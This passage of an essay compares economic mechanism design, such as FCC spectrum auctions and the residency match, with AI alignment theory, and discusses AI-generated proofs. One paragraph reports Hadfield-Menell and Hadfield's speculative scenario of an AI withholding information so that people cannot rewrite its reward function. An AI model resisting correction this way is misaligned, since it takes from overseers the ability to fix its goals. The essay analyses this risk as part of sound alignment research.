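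A designer whose machine learns from people's behaviour still has to describe those people. Parkes holds that designers have to elicit preferences and can't assume they know them. He also acknowledged in his Harvard interview that inferring preferences from behaviour presupposes that people choose rationally. This is the economists' old assumption about consumers, now applied to the people the machine serves. In Aguiar and Kashaev's data, 134 of the 154 people violated it.

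### Machines that do not exist yet

Roth could test his procedure on five years of real rankings. Alignment theorists often want results about systems more capable than any that exist, so they have no comparable data to test against. According to Simon, the engineers who first designed computers that many people could use at once had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of the early designs had serious defects, and most predictions of how they would perform were "startlingly inaccurate". Engineers learned how such systems behaved by building them and improving them in stages. Simon allowed that theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but he knew of no expert who could explain how.

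Designers can sometimes get partial evidence in advance. When the Federal Communications Commission, which runs American spectrum auctions, considered letting companies bid on packages of licences, it had no record of similar auctions to study. Economists ran laboratory versions, which showed that package bidding could work in simple settings but not how it would work with real companies. Experiments on today's AI models likewise give partial evidence about future models, and that evidence gets weaker the more future models differ from today's.

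The FCC could also correct its mistakes. In early auctions, some bidders used the last three digits of their bids to send rivals the number of a licence, sometimes as a threat. In 1997 the FCC limited bids to preset amounts, which ended the practice. In an earlier Australian auction of satellite television licences, a newcomer submitted a series of the highest bids, then withdrew them one at a time until it had the licences at a far lower price. The American designers learned from this and made bidders who withdrew liable for the difference in price.

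An AI system might prevent this kind of correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the problem to renegotiating a contract. If a contract turns out to be a mistake, the other party can demand payment for agreeing to change it, and the original terms determine the amount. Similarly, a machine that expected people to rewrite its reward function could withhold information to keep the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their analysis speculative because nobody knows whether such systems will exist. Developers currently retrain or replace their models whenever they want.

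If some future AI system could resist correction, alignment theorists would have a strong reason, which economists never had, to start work before the evidence was in. But a mistaken theory would also do more harm, because nobody could revise the design after seeing it fail. The possibility of such a system is therefore a reason both to do more theory and to rely on it less.

### When proofs become cheap

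Proofs were scarce for Debreu's generation of economists, and AI is making them much less so. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

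The checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. A checked proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already agree on what the hypothesis means. If an AI proved in Lean that every agent of a certain kind accepts correction, someone would still have to find out whether any real system is an agent of that kind. Simon accepted that a simulation is "no better than the assumptions built into it", and the same is true of a proof. In programmes such as guaranteed safe AI, the proof may therefore become the easy part, while modelling the world remains hard.

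Easier proofs could make premature mathematization more common. Leontief complained that economists spent their effort on deriving results and left the assumptions unchecked. The difficulty of derivation at least limited how many such results they could produce. Researchers in a field that rewards theorems could now produce far more of them than anyone has time to compare with the world.

AIs could also help theorists examine their assumptions. A theorist can ask an AI whether a result still holds under a weaker assumption, or under one that is unrealistic in a different way, and get a proof or a counterexample. Economists have always known they should do this, but each attempt could take months. An AI could also have searched logicists' axioms for unintended consequences like the one in the Yale shooting problem, although a person would have had to recognize that they were unintended.

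In his work on the residency match, Roth suspected that some theorem explained why large markets with few couples nearly always have a stable matching, but he had only simulations to support this. If an AI had proved such a theorem for him in 1995, he would still have had to count the couples and find out how many hospitals each student ranked.
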